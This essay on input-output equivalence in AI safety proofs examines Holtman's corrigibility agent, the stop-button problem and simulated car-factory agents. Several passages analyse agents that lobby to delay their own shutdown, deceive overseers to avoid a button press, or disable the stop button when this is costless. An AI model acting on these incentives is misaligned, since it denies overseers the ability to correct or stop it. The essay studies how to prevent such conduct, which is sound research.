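# Input-output equivalence as a modelling shortcut in AI safety proofs

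## Agents as functions and agents as programs

Two components of a machine are input-output equivalent if they give the same output for every possible history of inputs, even if they work differently inside. Some AI safety researchers use this relation as a modelling shortcut. An agent that plans ahead needs a component that predicts the results of its actions, but nobody has designed that component yet for the very capable agents these researchers have in mind. This makes it hard to prove anything about such an agent.

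One way to prove a safety property of an agent is to treat its predictor as a black box, describing only its inputs and outputs. One can then assume that the outputs match those of a perfect simulator of the world and derive what the whole agent would do. Holtman uses this approach in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019, second version 2020) to argue that a certain planning agent will not resist people who want to press its stop button.

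### Function and program

In 1995 Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, drew a sharp line between what an agent does and how it does it. They begin from the outside. An agent receives percepts, a percept being whatever its sensors deliver at one instant, and carries out actions. Write $\mathbf{O}$ for the set of possible percepts, $\mathbf{A}$ for the set of possible actions, and $\mathbf{O}^t$ for the set of percept histories up to time $t$. The *agent function* is a mapping

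$$f: \mathbf{O}^t \to \mathbf{A}$$

that gives one action for each history. It is an abstract object, and it contains no information on how anything finds the action.

The *agent program* is the code that someone writes. It runs on an architecture $M$, a fixed interpreter that at each time step takes the program, its internal state and the latest percept, and returns a new internal state and an action. The agent function that a program $l$ implements, which Russell and Subramanian write as $Agent(l, M)$, maps each possible percept history to the action $l$ produces when run on $M$ with that history.

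Each program on a given machine implements exactly one function, but many programs may implement the same function, and some functions cannot be implemented by any program on that machine. Russell and Subramanian illustrate the last case with tournament chess on a personal computer. A program can in principle search the game to its end and pick the best move, but it will run out of time first. They count "still thinking" as an output (a null action), so a program's speed affects which function it implements, and this program does not implement the function that plays the best move within the time limit.

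They then attach a score. A utility function $U$ assigns a number to each history of the environment's states, and an agent function $f$ in an environment $E$ produces one such history, $effects(f, E)$. The value of $f$ is the utility of that history, and the value of a program is simply the value of the function that it implements:

$$V(l, M, E) = V(Agent(l, M), E) = U(effects(Agent(l, M), E))$$

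Two programs with the same agent function earn the same score in every environment, so anyone proving something about the score can ignore which one is running. This follows directly from Russell and Subramanian's definition of an environment, in which the next state depends only on the current state and the agent's action. An environment that reacted to the program's internal state would fall outside their definition.

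### One function, two programs

The textbook chapter *Intelligent Agents* gives an example small enough to check by hand, a vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares, A and B. The vacuum cleaner perceives which square it is on and whether that square is dirty. Its agent function is to suck if the square is dirty and otherwise move to the other square.

One program for this function calculates. It tests for dirt, outputs "suck" if it finds any, and otherwise works out which square is the other one and outputs a move in that direction. Another program does nothing of the kind and reads a table:

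| Latest percept | Action |
|---|---|
| A, clean | Move right |
| A, dirty | Suck |
| B, clean | Move left |
| B, dirty | Suck |

Neither program uses earlier percepts, and the latest percept has only four possible values, so four comparisons are enough to show that the programs give the same output for every history. This makes them input-output equivalent. An engineer could tell them apart by opening the cleaner, but not by only watching its actions. Mathematicians likewise treat "add 5, then double" and "double, then add 10" as two recipes for the same function.

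Two components that use chance are equivalent if they have the same probability distribution over outputs for every history. This is harder to check from outside, because an observer would have to repeat each history many times to estimate the probabilities.

Equivalence also depends on how precisely one reads the output. In *Intelligent Agents*, an earlier version of the same chapter, Russell and Norvig (1995) use the square-root key of a pocket calculator as an example. Their table lists 1.095445115010332 as the root of 1.2. Their program has no table and applies Newton's method, starting from a guess of 1 and moving to 1.1, then about 1.09545455, then about 1.09544512. It stops once the square of the guess is within $10^{-15}$ of the input. The table and the program agree to the fifteen digits that the specification requires, but they might well differ on a longer display.

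### Markov decision processes

A function alone doesn't provide enough structure for calculations about an agent that plans. Holtman takes the extra structure from the Markov decision process, a standard model of decisions over time. It has a set of states $W$ and a set of actions $A$. Transition probabilities $p(w, a, w')$ give the chance that action $a$ in state $w$ leads to state $w'$, and for each $w$ and $a$ they sum to 1 over all $w'$. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A reward $R(w, w')$ scores each move from one state to the next, and a discount factor $\gamma$, above 0 and at most 1, multiplies a reward once for every step the agent waits for it.

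A policy is a function from states to actions. The value function gives, for each state, the expected discounted sum of future rewards from there. For an agent that always chooses as well as possible it satisfies

$$V(w) = \max_{a \in A} \sum_{w' \in W} p(w, a, w')\,\bigl(R(w, w') + \gamma V(w')\bigr)$$

and the best policy picks, in each state, an action that reaches this maximum.

Take a machine with two states, slow and fast. In the slow state the agent can leave the machine alone, in which case it stays slow, or tune it, which makes it fast with probability 0.5. A step that starts and ends slow earns 1. A step in which the machine changes over earns 0, because production stops. Once fast, the machine stays fast and earns 2 a step. Let $\gamma$ be 0.9. A fast machine is then worth $2 + 0.9 \times 2 + 0.81 \times 2 + \dots = 20$. An agent that never tunes gets 10 from the slow state. For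 an agent that tunes until it succeeds,

$$V(\text{slow}) = 0.5\,(0 + 0.9 \times 20) + 0.5\,(1 + 0.9\,V(\text{slow}))$$

which gives $9.5 / 0.55$, or about 17.3. Tuning is the better policy. With $\gamma$ at 0.3 the answer flips, because the future counts for so little: about 1.43 for leaving the machine alone against 1.09 for tuning.

The calculation uses the number 0.5 but does not depend on how a program obtains it. Whether the program derives the number from the physics of the gears or reads it off a list, the agent with $\gamma = 0.9$ tunes the machine.

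Each state in Holtman's model holds the entire information content of the universe at one time step, together with a record of all earlier steps. People, their institutions and the weather are all part of $p$. A policy in this model is therefore an agent function whose percept is the whole world. Holtman acknowledges that no real agent has such a percept.

### What a correctness proof contains

A correctness proof consists of a specification of the exact property the agent should have, a model of the agent and its world, assumptions that narrow down the worlds in question, and a derivation of the specification from the model and assumptions. Russell and Subramanian list much the same steps for their own proofs: describe the environment and the utility function, fix a class of machines, propose a way to construct the agent, and prove that the construction works.

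Under one clause of Holtman's specification, once somebody has pressed the button, the agent must take exactly the action that an agent built only to follow the shutdown rewards would take in the same situation. Under another, before the press, it must act exactly like an agent that has only the ordinary rewards. Both clauses constrain only the agent's actions and allow any computation that produces them, so the specification is itself a statement about inputs and outputs.

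He assumes that the agent's actions leave its own reward function unchanged, and that neither the rewards nor the physics of the world depend on which reward function the agent has. He then writes out the formula for one agent's choice in full and substitutes equal terms until it becomes the formula for the other agent's choice.

The theorem can't be proved without assumptions like these. Holtman imagines an "Unstoppable Weasel" that gets into the agent's computing core and chews the wiring until the reward function is scrambled. No agent is corrigible in a universe that contains this weasel. A reader can therefore accept the whole proof and still doubt that its conclusion holds for a real machine, either because an assumption is false for that machine or because the specification missed what people wanted.

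### Corrigibility and the stop button

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) calls an agent corrigible if it cooperates with what its makers regard as a corrective intervention, despite its default incentives to resist. These incentives can arise without malice or fear of death, because an agent that maximises some utility function $U$ will usually achieve less of $U$ if somebody switches it off or gives it a different goal. Preventing this is therefore useful for almost any $U$.

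Holtman points out in forum comments on his paper that the word "corrigibility" has since come to cover two different things. The 2015 paper is about what he calls "button-corrigibility", which is indifference to a special act, such as a button press, by which people change the agent's goals. "Preference-learner-corrigibility" is the property of an agent that keeps learning what people want, partly from their corrections.

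Soares and colleagues suppose that the programmers have a utility function $U_N$ for normal operation, possibly a flawed one, and another, $U_S$, for shutting down. They look for a way to combine the two into a single $U$ that meets five requirements:

1. $U$ must give the agent an incentive to shut down if somebody presses the button.
2. $U$ must not give the agent an incentive to prevent the press.
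3. $U$ must not give the agent an incentive to press the button itself or otherwise bring about a press.
4. $U$ must give the agent an incentive to build sub-agents and successor agents only in so far as those also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise the agent should maximise $U_N$.

The second and third requirements are in tension. Suppose that an honest action yields 10 if nobody presses the button and leaves a 50% chance of a press, while a deceptive action yields 9 if nobody presses it and cuts that chance to 10%. Let $c$ be the utility that the agent gets for shutting down after a press. Honesty has an expected utility of $5 + 0.5c$ and deception $8.1 + 0.1c$, so deception is better for the agent whenever $c$ is below 7.75. Now suppose a different deceptive action also yields 9 without a press but raises the chance of a press to 90%. Its expected utility is $0.9 + 0.9c$, which is better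 than honesty whenever $c$ is above 10.25. If deception reduces the no-press utility by less, the two thresholds are closer together. If the reduction is almost zero, only a $c$ of about 10, the utility available without a press, removes both incentives to deceive. Soares and colleagues prove the general result in two theorems. They add that an agent with too high a $c$ might deliberately do harm to get its makers to press the button.

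Holtman found the same pattern in a simulated car factory. The agent earns 2 for each petrol car until people press a button that means "stop making petrol cars", and loses 2 for each one after that. Electric cars earn 1 throughout. People press the button after the sixth time step unless the agent gives up one car in ten to lobby for an earlier or later press. With these rewards, the agent obeyed the button but lobbied to delay the press, so it met the first requirement and failed the second. When Holtman raised the post-press reward for electric cars to 2, the lobbying stopped, and at 2.5 the agent lobbied for an earlier press. The simulated agent plans perfectly and learns nothing, so the runs are evidence of what the reward function favours, not of how a trained system would behave.

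Not everybody wants all five requirements. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) drops the ban on causing shutdown requests, allowing that an agent might do well to encourage its own shutdown when its actions would lead to catastrophe. The fourth requirement gives designers the most trouble. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) claims to meet the other four outright but needs an extension for the fourth. Holtman says his agents satisfy all five, but for the fourth he relies on the expectation that advanced agents will prefer sub-agents they can stop, because they may later need them for something else. That guess about incentives is plausible, but it is weaker support than the equations he offers for the first and fifth.

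In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2026), Nayebi claims the first complete formal solution for the off-switch game, a model in which a machine can wait for a person's approval, act without it or turn itself off. Nayebi also gives a proof that no single reward function can meet all five requirements across a class of environments in which, among other things, the agent can overwrite its future rewards with a large constant. This probably does not contradict Holtman's result for an agent with a single reward function, because Holtman assumes that the agent leaves its reward function alone, while Nayebi's class includes environments designed to give the agent an incentive to change it.

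The list of requirements may also be too short. One of Holtman's simulated agents did not give up even one petrol car to save the electric-car line that it would need after the button press. He therefore added a sixth requirement, that the agent keep the sensors and actuators that its shutdown behaviour depends on in working order. He reports that his later paper describes an agent that provably meets all six requirements and is still less corrigible than one would like.

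## The perfect simulator as a model of prediction

A Markov decision process contains the true probabilities of each action's outcomes, but a planning agent can use them only if it has some way of working them out. Holtman leaves that method unspecified and defines his agent by the action it takes, which is the one an exhaustive search with perfect knowledge of physics would find.

### An agent defined by its choices

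The search follows every action along every possible future of the universe, adds up the discounted rewards and weights each future by its probability. In the notation already used for Markov decision processes, write

$$Q(w, a) = \sum_{w' \in W} p(w, a, w')\,\bigl(R(w, w') + \gamma V(w')\bigr)$$

for the expected discounted total if the agent takes action $a$ in state $w$ and chooses as well as possible afterwards. Holtman's definition of the agent then comes down to two equations:

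$$\pi^*(w) = \operatorname*{pickargmax}_{a \in A} Q(w, a) \tag{1}$$

$$V(w) = \max_{a \in A} Q(w, a) \tag{2}$$

Here $\pi^*(w)$ is the action the agent takes in state $w$. The operator pickargmax returns an action with the highest $Q$. If several actions tie, the equation doesn't specify which one pickargmax returns.

Equation (2) is the value function again, which gives the best total, while equation (1) gives the action. Each $V(w')$ inside $Q$ expands by the same equation into states one step later, and so on to the end of time, so computing it literally would require an exhaustive search.

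The perfect simulator in these equations is $p$. Given a world state and an action, it returns the true probability of every next state.

Equation (1) specifies which action the agent takes, but not how a real agent would find it. A lookup table or a search that skipped hopeless branches would satisfy the equation if it produced the same action. Holtman would prefer that no real machine run the full search, because it would simulate people, and those people would suffer in some of the futures the agent goes on to reject. He suggests computing such futures in less detail and less far ahead, and says his safety mechanism would still work.

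Perfect prediction does not make the agent's choices sensible either. $Q$ is a plain average, so the agent would accept a bet that either quadruples car production or reduces it to nothing, even if the chance of winning were only slightly above 25%. Most people would refuse, because they also want output to be predictable.

The two equations describe a simplified agent whose reward function lies outside the universe, where no physical process can reach it. Holtman calls such a reward function "Platonic". An agent gains nothing by protecting it. Soares and colleagues had found that their design gave the agent no incentive to preserve its shutdown behaviour, and Holtman thinks this was partly because they used a Platonic model. His full agent therefore reads its reward function from the world state and takes into account that something might change it. The predictor stays outside the universe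 in both versions, so it takes no time, uses no energy and cannot break.

### A copy of the physics

Holtman gives his simulated agent a perfect predictor by running a copy of the simulated universe's physics code whenever the agent plans. The programmer has already written this code, which takes a state and an action and returns what happens next. The predictions are therefore correct by construction, and the simulator needs no learning process. Nobody can run equation (1) for the real universe, because nobody has its physics as a program.

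Holtman says that superintelligence, in the sense of being maximally adapted to one's universe, is "not that difficult" to implement this way. Most of the work went into inventing tests for the code. He contrasts his simulator with *AI Safety Gridworlds*, by Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017), a set of small test worlds in which agents learn by trial and error. An agent there may misbehave because it learned badly, which cannot happen in his simulator.

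### The car factory

The invented universe is the car factory, which runs for 25 time steps. In each step the agent takes one of five actions:

| Action | Symbol | Reward before the press | Reward after the press |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build 10 petrol cars | `p` | 20 | −20 |
| Build 9 petrol cars, lobby for a later press | `>` | 18 | −18 |
| Build 9 petrol cars, lobby for an earlier press | `<` | 18 | −18 |
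| Build 10 electric cars | `e` | 10 | 10 |
| Do nothing | `0` | 0 | 0 |

Without lobbying, people press the button at the end of step 6. *Lobbying power* is the number of steps by which one lobbying action moves the button press. Holtman uses this one number to cover the agent's intelligence, the loopholes that remain in its rules against lobbying, and how well people and their institutions resist. He suggests reading the button press as a new law that bans the sale of petrol cars, and the rewards per car as profit margins.

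Even this small world has $5^{25}$ possible sequences of actions, about $3 \times 10^{17}$. Holtman reports that all the simulations shown in his paper take less than two seconds on a single 2.1 GHz processor core. That is enough time for roughly four billion clock cycles, so his program can't be trying the sequences one at a time. It uses computational shortcuts to find the same actions that an exhaustive search would, which makes the simulated agent itself an example of a program that produces the same outputs as the search through a different internal process.

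Each lobbying step reduces the agent's reward by only 2, because the factory builds nine petrol cars instead of ten. Delaying the press by one step gains the agent 10 before discounting, because it earns 20 from petrol cars in that step instead of 10 from electric cars. Holtman uses a discount factor of 0.9 in all his simulations. The table shows the traces he prints for the uncorrected agent, with `#` marking the press. The totals in the last column are calculated from these traces and the rewards above, discounted to the first step.

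| Lobbying power | Action trace | Press | Discounted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | `pppppp#eeeeeeeeeeeeeeeeeee` | after step 6 | 139.7 |
| 0.1 | `ppppp>p#eeeeeeeeeeeeeeeeee` | after step 7 | 143.8 |
| 0.5 | `>>>>>>>>>>>p#eeeeeeeeeeeee` | after step 12 | 150.9 |
| 1.0 | `ppppp>>>>>>>>>>>>>>>>>>>p#` | after step 25 | 175.4 |
| 1.5 | `ppppp>p>>p>>p>>p>>p>>p>>p` | never | 178.8 |

At a lobbying power of 0.1, the agent lobbies exactly once. This delays the press by a tenth of a step, but the press can only fall between two steps, so it moves from the end of step 6 to the end of step 7. The agent gives up 2 in step 6 and gains 10 in step 7, which is worth 9 when discounted to step 6, for a net gain of 7. Delaying the press by another step would take eleven lobbying actions, and the agent has only seven steps before the press.

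At 0.5 the agent lobbies from the first step. Valued from the start, the last step of delay adds 3.14 and the two extra lobbying actions it requires subtract 2.70, so the net gain is only 0.44.

At a lobbying power of 1.0, each lobbying action delays the button press by exactly one step. The agent builds at full output for five steps, because a loss matters less the later it comes, and then lobbies in every step but the last. People press the button only after the factory has built its last car. At 1.5, thirteen lobbying actions prevent a press during the factory's lifetime, and in the trace for 5.0, four are enough. The amount of lobbying therefore rises and then falls as lobbying power increases, so judging these agents by how often they lobby would make the strongest one seem fairly harmless.

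All of this depends on the agent foreseeing the press. If it did not, it would build petrol cars for six steps whatever its lobbying power, and its trace would look like the one for 0.0.

### The simulator as a check on the proofs

Holtman developed the simulator, the mathematical model and the proofs together, and used each to look for mistakes in the others. He tested the code by implementing Soares and colleagues' earlier design, whose faults were already known from pencil-and-paper analysis.

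In one of these faults, the agent can bet a step's production, getting 20 cars if it wins and none if it loses, and can build a small arm that presses the button after a loss. Soares and colleagues had argued that their design would make this attractive because the agent is compensated for the press. In the simulation, an agent with a version of their design took the bet even with a 30% chance of winning. An agent with Holtman's design, which adds a balancing term to the reward at the press, refused at 40%, was indifferent at 50% and accepted at 60%. This agrees with a hand calculation, since a 50% chance of 20 cars is worth the same as the 10 cars the agent can build without betting.

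The simulations also revealed a fault caused by perfect prediction. The earlier design compensates the agent by an amount that depends on what it could have expected if nobody pressed the button. In the car factory, the agent often knows for certain that somebody is about to press it. The condition that nobody does then has probability zero, so the expected amount is undefined, like a division by zero. Holtman had the simulator use zero instead, a more or less arbitrary choice, and the agent continued to lobby. If the agent had even slight doubts about whether the button would be pressed, the expected amount would have been defined.

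He then removed the condition from the formula. At lobbying powers of 0.2 and 0.5 the agent stopped lobbying, and a tester who stopped there might have accepted the design. At 1.0 and above it lobbied for an earlier press. The formula replays the agent's latest action, and if this was a lobbying step, its nine petrol cars count as +18 under the old rewards and −18 under the new ones. The agent receives the difference of 36 as an undeserved bonus at the press, and discounting makes an early bonus worth more than a late one.

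Such runs make plain errors in the proofs' algebra less likely, since the simulator implements the same model by a different route. But the simulator can handle only universes with finitely many states and time steps, while Holtman's proofs also cover infinite ones. Holtman wrote both the simulator and the proofs, and anything the shared model leaves out is missing from both. He asks for an independent re-implementation. The first version of his simulator had rounding errors that made the press come one step late in a few traces. He discovered one serious flaw in his agent only when he couldn't finish a proof.

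### AIXI, an ideal predictor that starts out ignorant

A better-known ideal agent treats prediction differently. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, begins with an agent that he calls AIμ. It knows the true probability distribution $\mu$ over the environments it might be in, and it follows the policy

$$\pi^{\mu} = \arg\max_{\pi} \sum_{q} \mu(q)\, V(\pi, q)$$

where $q$ runs over the possible environments and $V(\pi, q)$ is the total reward that policy $\pi$ earns in environment $q$. This is the closer relative of Holtman's agent. Hutter calls its optimality obvious by construction, and he remarks of the simplest version, in which the agent knows a deterministic environment completely, that this unrealistic assumption "has trivialized everything". For him that is a reason to move on. Holtman wants prediction to be trivial, because his subject is what the agent does with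 its predictions.

Hutter gets the agent AIXI by replacing knowledge of $\mu$ with a universal prior, a fixed set of starting weights for every environment that a computer program could generate. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) gives a program $q$ the weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$, where $\ell(q)$ is its length in bits, so each extra bit halves the weight. As AIXI gains experience, it drops the programs that do not fit what it has seen.

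The car factory shows how much the two ideals can differ. With a lobbying power of 0.1, only one lobbying step can be worthwhile. That step gives up 2 and brings in 9 if it works, so the agent should lobby if the probability that lobbying works is above $2/9$, about 0.22. Holtman's agent knows that it works, so it lobbies. Suppose AIXI has only two candidate programs, one in which lobbying works and one in which it does nothing, and its observations so far fit both equally well. AIXI lobbies if the "works" program is one bit longer than the other, which gives it a probability of $1/3$, but not if it is two bits longer, which gives it a probability of $1/5$. The two agents are therefore not input-output equivalent, and a proof about one does not automatically hold for the other.

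AIXI is also optimal in a weaker sense. According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), no other agent has a higher expected reward averaged over all computable environments, weighted by the prior, but AIXI does not get the highest reward in every environment. Its behaviour depends heavily on the prior. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) gives the example of a "dogmatic prior", under which the agent is almost sure that it will never receive any more reward if it once departs from some fixed policy. If that policy were to build only electric cars, the agent would never try a petrol car and so never learn that petrol cars yield twice the reward. It would never lobby either, and an observer might think it corrigible, although it would be behaving this way only because it was badly informed.

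Nobody could build either ideal for the real world. Holtman's agent needs knowledge that nobody has, although it runs in seconds in a universe that somebody has specified. AIXI is uncomputable, so no program could implement it exactly, even in the car factory. Hutter constructs a bounded version that considers only programs up to length $l$ with a time limit $t$, but its computation time is still of the order of $t \cdot 2^l$. For programs of 100 bits, $2^l$ is already above $10^{30}$.

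The two models also differ in which parts of the agent the environment can access. Hutter's agent and environment are separate machines, and neither can access the other's working memory, so the environment can react only to the agent's outputs. Holtman's full agent has its reward function inside the universe, where a physical process might detect or change it.

### Is a perfect predictor the hardest case?

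One defence of safety proofs about agents that nobody can build is that a perfect predictor is the hardest case for a safety mechanism. An agent that searches every possible future will find any profitable way around the stop button. If even this agent leaves the button alone, no profitable way around it exists, so a less capable agent can't find one either.

Holtman's simulations lend this some support. An agent that could not foresee the button press would not lobby, and the faulty formula that rewarded an early press did no visible harm until the agent's lobbying power reached 1.0. In both cases, a test on a weak agent would have missed the problem.

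The defence holds for agents whose only weakness is overlooking opportunities, but a weak predictor can also see opportunities that don't exist. The proof is about the action with the highest $Q$. A weaker agent takes the action with the highest $\hat{Q}$, its estimate of $Q$. If that is a different action, the proof does not apply to the agent.

Holtman describes a case of this kind, in which his corrected agent would, in some universes, benefit from a device that can sense which reward function the agent is running. With such a device in place, the agent would lobby for an earlier press. He considers shielding the agent's hardware so thoroughly that no such device could work. A perfect predictor would know that the device is useless and put no resources into it. An agent with a mistaken model of physics might believe that the device works and build it, because its choice depends only on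 what its model predicts.

Errors also do more damage the more options an agent compares. Suppose that building petrol cars is worth 20 and the agent knows this exactly. It also considers a thousand untried actions, each really worth 10, and its estimates of these have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 5. The largest of a thousand such errors is about 16 on average, so the best-looking untried action seems to be worth about 26. The agent takes it and gets 10 instead of 20. If a few of the untried actions were disastrous and the agent's model was wrong about them, the agent could just as easily choose one of those. Holtman recognises the problem and calls the resulting incentive unsafe. He proposes that the agent estimate how uncertain each prediction is and lower the value it assigns to actions whose outcomes it cannot predict well. A perfect predictor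 does not need this correction, so its good behaviour is not evidence that the correction works.

He claims, without relying on the hardest-case argument, that the proofs remain valid for a weaker agent with a learned predictor if the predictor is consistent in the way the derivation requires. This is plausible, since the algebra doesn't depend on the probabilities being true. But the result then shows only that the agent, given its own model, sees no advantage in delaying the press. It may still cut the button's cable by accident, even if it sees no advantage in doing so.

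Even with perfect prediction, the most powerful agent is not always the hardest to keep safe. Holtman (2020), in *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function*, returns to the car factory, where people can now update the agent's rewards through a terminal. If the factory keeps building petrol cars for three steps after an update, they attack it and disable the equipment for making them. The agent can lobby to delay the attack. At some intermediate levels of lobbying power, the corrected agent lobbied even though it meets both safety properties Holtman proves for it, but the incentive disappeared at higher levels. Holtman attributes the lobbying to the balancing term, which includes the value of an imaginary future in which the update has no effect and the attack is still coming.

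## Why one component can replace another in a proof

In Holtman's equations the predictor $p$ appears only as a source of numbers. If a real predictor returns the same numbers as a perfect simulator, a proof can use the simulator in its place. This step fails in some ordinary situations, even though it seems obvious, and going through the proof makes it easier to see which.

### The substitution principle

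Suppose two functions $f$ and $g$ return the same value for every input. According to the substitution principle, an expression that uses $f$ only by applying it to arguments keeps its value when $g$ replaces every occurrence of $f$.

To prove this, one has to fix what counts as an expression. Let $h$ stand for the component, whichever of the two it is. An expression $E[h]$ is anything one can build in finitely many steps of these kinds:

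- write down a constant or a variable;
- apply a fixed operation, such as addition or multiplication, to expressions;
- apply $h$ to expressions, as in $h(E_1, \dots, E_k)$;
- take a sum or a maximum over a set, as in $\sum_{x \in X} E_1$ or $\max_{x \in X} E_1$, where the expression $E_1$ may contain $x$.

The claim is then that $E[f]$ and $E[g]$ have the same value, whatever values their variables take. The proof is by induction on the structure of the expression, taking each building step in turn and assuming that the claim holds for the smaller parts.

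- A constant or a variable doesn't contain $h$, so $E[f]$ and $E[g]$ are the same expression.
- For a fixed operation, the parts have equal values by assumption, and addition or multiplication gives equal results for equal inputs.
- For $h(E_1, \dots, E_k)$, the arguments have the same values $v_1, \dots, v_k$ in both versions. The results are $f(v_1, \dots, v_k)$ and $g(v_1, \dots, v_k)$, which are equal because $f$ and $g$ agree on every input. Only this step uses the agreement.
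- For a sum over $X$, the part inside has the same value in both versions for each $x$, so both versions add up the same numbers. A maximum works the same way.

This is why, in the example of the slow and fast machine, it made no difference how a program obtained the probability 0.5.

The proof needs one more argument for an agent that runs forever, because the agent's value function expands without end and induction covers only expressions built in finitely many steps. If rewards are bounded and $\gamma$ is below 1, we can define $V_n$ as the best total over the next $n$ steps. Each $V_n$ is a finite expression, so it is the same for $f$ and $g$. As $n$ grows, $V_n$ approaches $V$, so $V$ is the same too. With $\gamma$ at 0.9 and rewards between −20 and 20 a step, the rewards after the first hundred steps change the total by less than 0.01. Holtman also allows $\gamma = 1$, but an endless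 sum of rewards may then have no finite value, so his proofs need the extra assumption that it has one.

### Four premises

Applying the principle to a machine takes more than two functions that agree. Call everything that surrounds the component and uses its outputs the *context*, which includes the rest of the agent and the world. The *interface* consists of the inputs and outputs through which the proof allows the context to interact with the component. The argument then has four premises:

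1. The specification concerns only outputs.
2. The context reaches the component only through the interface.
3. The two components agree on every input that the context can supply, including hypothetical inputs.
4. They agree over whole histories of calls, with the same joint distribution of outputs, and not merely on each call taken singly.

Any one of these can fail while the other three hold.

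A specification might limit a car factory's computer to 10 kilowatt-hours a day. A predictor that looks up its answers in a table uses 1, and one that simulates the physics uses 50. They make the same predictions and the factory builds the same cars, but only the table keeps within the limit. A proof about the cars therefore still holds when one predictor replaces the other, but not a proof about electricity use. Holtman's worry that an exhaustive search would simulate suffering people is a similar objection, since a lookup table with the same outputs would avoid that problem. A designer who cares about energy can add the meter reading to the component's output, but then the two predictors are no longer equivalent. Russell and Subramanian did something similar for time when they counted "still thinking" as an output.

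Now suppose the specification concerns only cars, not electricity, but the factory's controller has a clock and does nothing in a time step if no prediction arrives within a second. The table takes a millisecond, so the factory builds ten petrol cars for a reward of 20, but the simulation takes two seconds, so the factory builds nothing. The substitution fails because the controller's behaviour depends on the predictor's running time as well as its output. The induction has no step for an expression such as $\text{time}(h(x))$, whose value depends on how the program computes $h(x)$. Holtman excludes the problem by leaving the predictor outside the universe, where it takes no time. A sensor that could read the agent's memory would also violate the premise that the rest of the system uses only the predictor's output.

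Differences inside a component are harmless if the context cannot reach them. Pitts (2002), in *Operational Semantics and Program Equivalence*, gives an example in ML, a family of programming languages whose programs can store values in memory cells. Two functions each take a number and return the running total of all numbers so far. One stores the total in a private cell, while the other stores the negative of the total and flips the sign before returning it. After the inputs 3 and 4, one cell holds 7 and the other −7, but both functions have returned 3 and then 7. Given the same inputs, one cell always holds the negative of the other, so the outputs never differ. Pitts points out that this reasoning depends on a claim that is not immediately obvious, namely that an ML program can learn about the cells only by calling the functions. The claim would be false if a debugger displayed the cells.

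### Inputs that never occur

A planning agent calls its predictor on actions it will never take. Suppose a faulty predictor is right about electric cars but wrongly predicts that the petrol line will break down and earn nothing. Before the button press, an agent with this predictor expects 10 from electric cars and 0 from petrol cars, so it builds electric cars and earns 10, as predicted. An engineer could compare predictions with results for years and find no error, because the agent never tries the petrol line. An agent with a perfect simulator would build petrol cars from the start and earn 20. The two agents therefore behave differently, even though their predictors agree on every action the faulty agent takes.

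Most of what a planner computes is hypothetical in this sense. The agent in the car factory carries out only one of its many possible sequences of actions, so the log of a complete run can be used to check only 25 predictions. Holtman's balancing term adds another kind of hypothetical input. When the button is pressed, the term includes the value of a future in which the agent continues under its old rewards. The predictor has to be right about that future too, even though it can no longer happen.

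Agreement on every conceivable input is still more than the proof needs. The induction goes through if $f$ and $g$ agree on the arguments that come up while one evaluates $E[f]$. If they agree on those, the same arguments come up in $E[g]$. A predictor could therefore return nonsense for world states that no sequence of actions leads to, and the agent's choice would stay the same. (A replacement that only has to meet the same requirements, without matching every output, calls for a weaker relation known as refinement.)

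### Repeated calls

The need to compare whole histories is clearest with components that use chance. Imagine two predictors of a fair coin. The fresh predictor flips a new coin at every call. The repeating predictor flips once, at the first call, and returns that result ever after. Looked at one call at a time they are the same, since each call returns heads with probability 0.5. Now let the context call the predictor twice and pay out if the two answers agree:

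| Answers to two calls | Fresh predictor | Repeating predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Heads, tails | 0.25 | 0 |
| Tails, heads | 0.25 | 0 |
| Tails, tails | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Chance that the bet wins | 0.5 | 1 |

The same thing could happen in a planner that estimates a probability by sampling. A hundred calls to the fresh predictor would give an estimate usually within 0.1 of 0.5. The same number of calls to the repeating predictor would always give 0 or 1, so the planner would wrongly treat the outcome as certain.

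Holtman's $p$ avoids this problem because it returns a probability rather than a sample, so calling it twice with the same arguments gives the same number. If someone replaced it with a predictor that samples possible futures, which is a natural way to build one, the proof would need the stronger form of agreement.

### Why ties need a rule

The building steps above include sums and maxima but not pickargmax, the operator that turns expected totals into an action. The proof can include pickargmax only if it is a function of the totals, meaning that it must return the same action whenever it is given the same actions with the same totals. Holtman's basic definition doesn't guarantee this, because it leaves open the choice between tied actions.

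Suppose two actions tie and the agent takes whichever one it finishes evaluating first. A faster predictor might change which evaluation finishes first, and so change the action, even though every total was the same. Holtman therefore makes the choice deterministic in his proofs. Actions in his model are sequences of commands, so the agent can take the shortest of the tied sequences and, if several are equally short, the one that comes first in alphanumeric order. At the end of the derivation, once he has turned one agent's formula into another's, he can conclude that the two agents take the same action because the choice is deterministic. If the choice were random with fixed probabilities, he could conclude only that they take each action equally often.

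How an agent chooses between equally good actions matters because they are equally good only by the agent's own reward function. In one of Holtman's simulations, the corrected agent can press or disable its own stop button at the third step. If doing either reduces that step's production by 1%, the agent leaves the button alone. If production is unaffected, carrying on, pressing the button and disabling it are equally good by the agent's reward function. Breaking the tie by alphanumeric order is good enough for the proof, but it could just as well select the action that disables the button. Holtman's remedy is to build the hardware so that interfering with the button always uses up resources the agent could have used to make cars.

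Ties also affect the totals once an agent can change its own reward function. The present agent then has to evaluate the choices of a successor agent with different rewards, and two actions that tie for the successor may not tie for the present agent. For example, suppose the successor would earn 2 for each electric car before the press, while the present agent earns 1. The successor is indifferent between ten petrol cars and ten electric cars, but the present agent's rewards for them are 20 and 10. Holtman's simulator follows all tied actions and counts the worst of them, so the simulated agent does not make this change. If the successor were certain to break the tie in favour of petrol cars, the present agent would lose no reward by making the change.

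For the proof, Holtman adds that if some of the tied actions are sure to leave the reward function unchanged, the agent takes one of those. Otherwise the agent could drift from one reward function to an equivalent one, which would make the proof much harder to manage. Even with all these rules, two predictors that agree only approximately can lead to different actions, because an error in the last digit of one total is enough to break a tie.

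### Contextual equivalence

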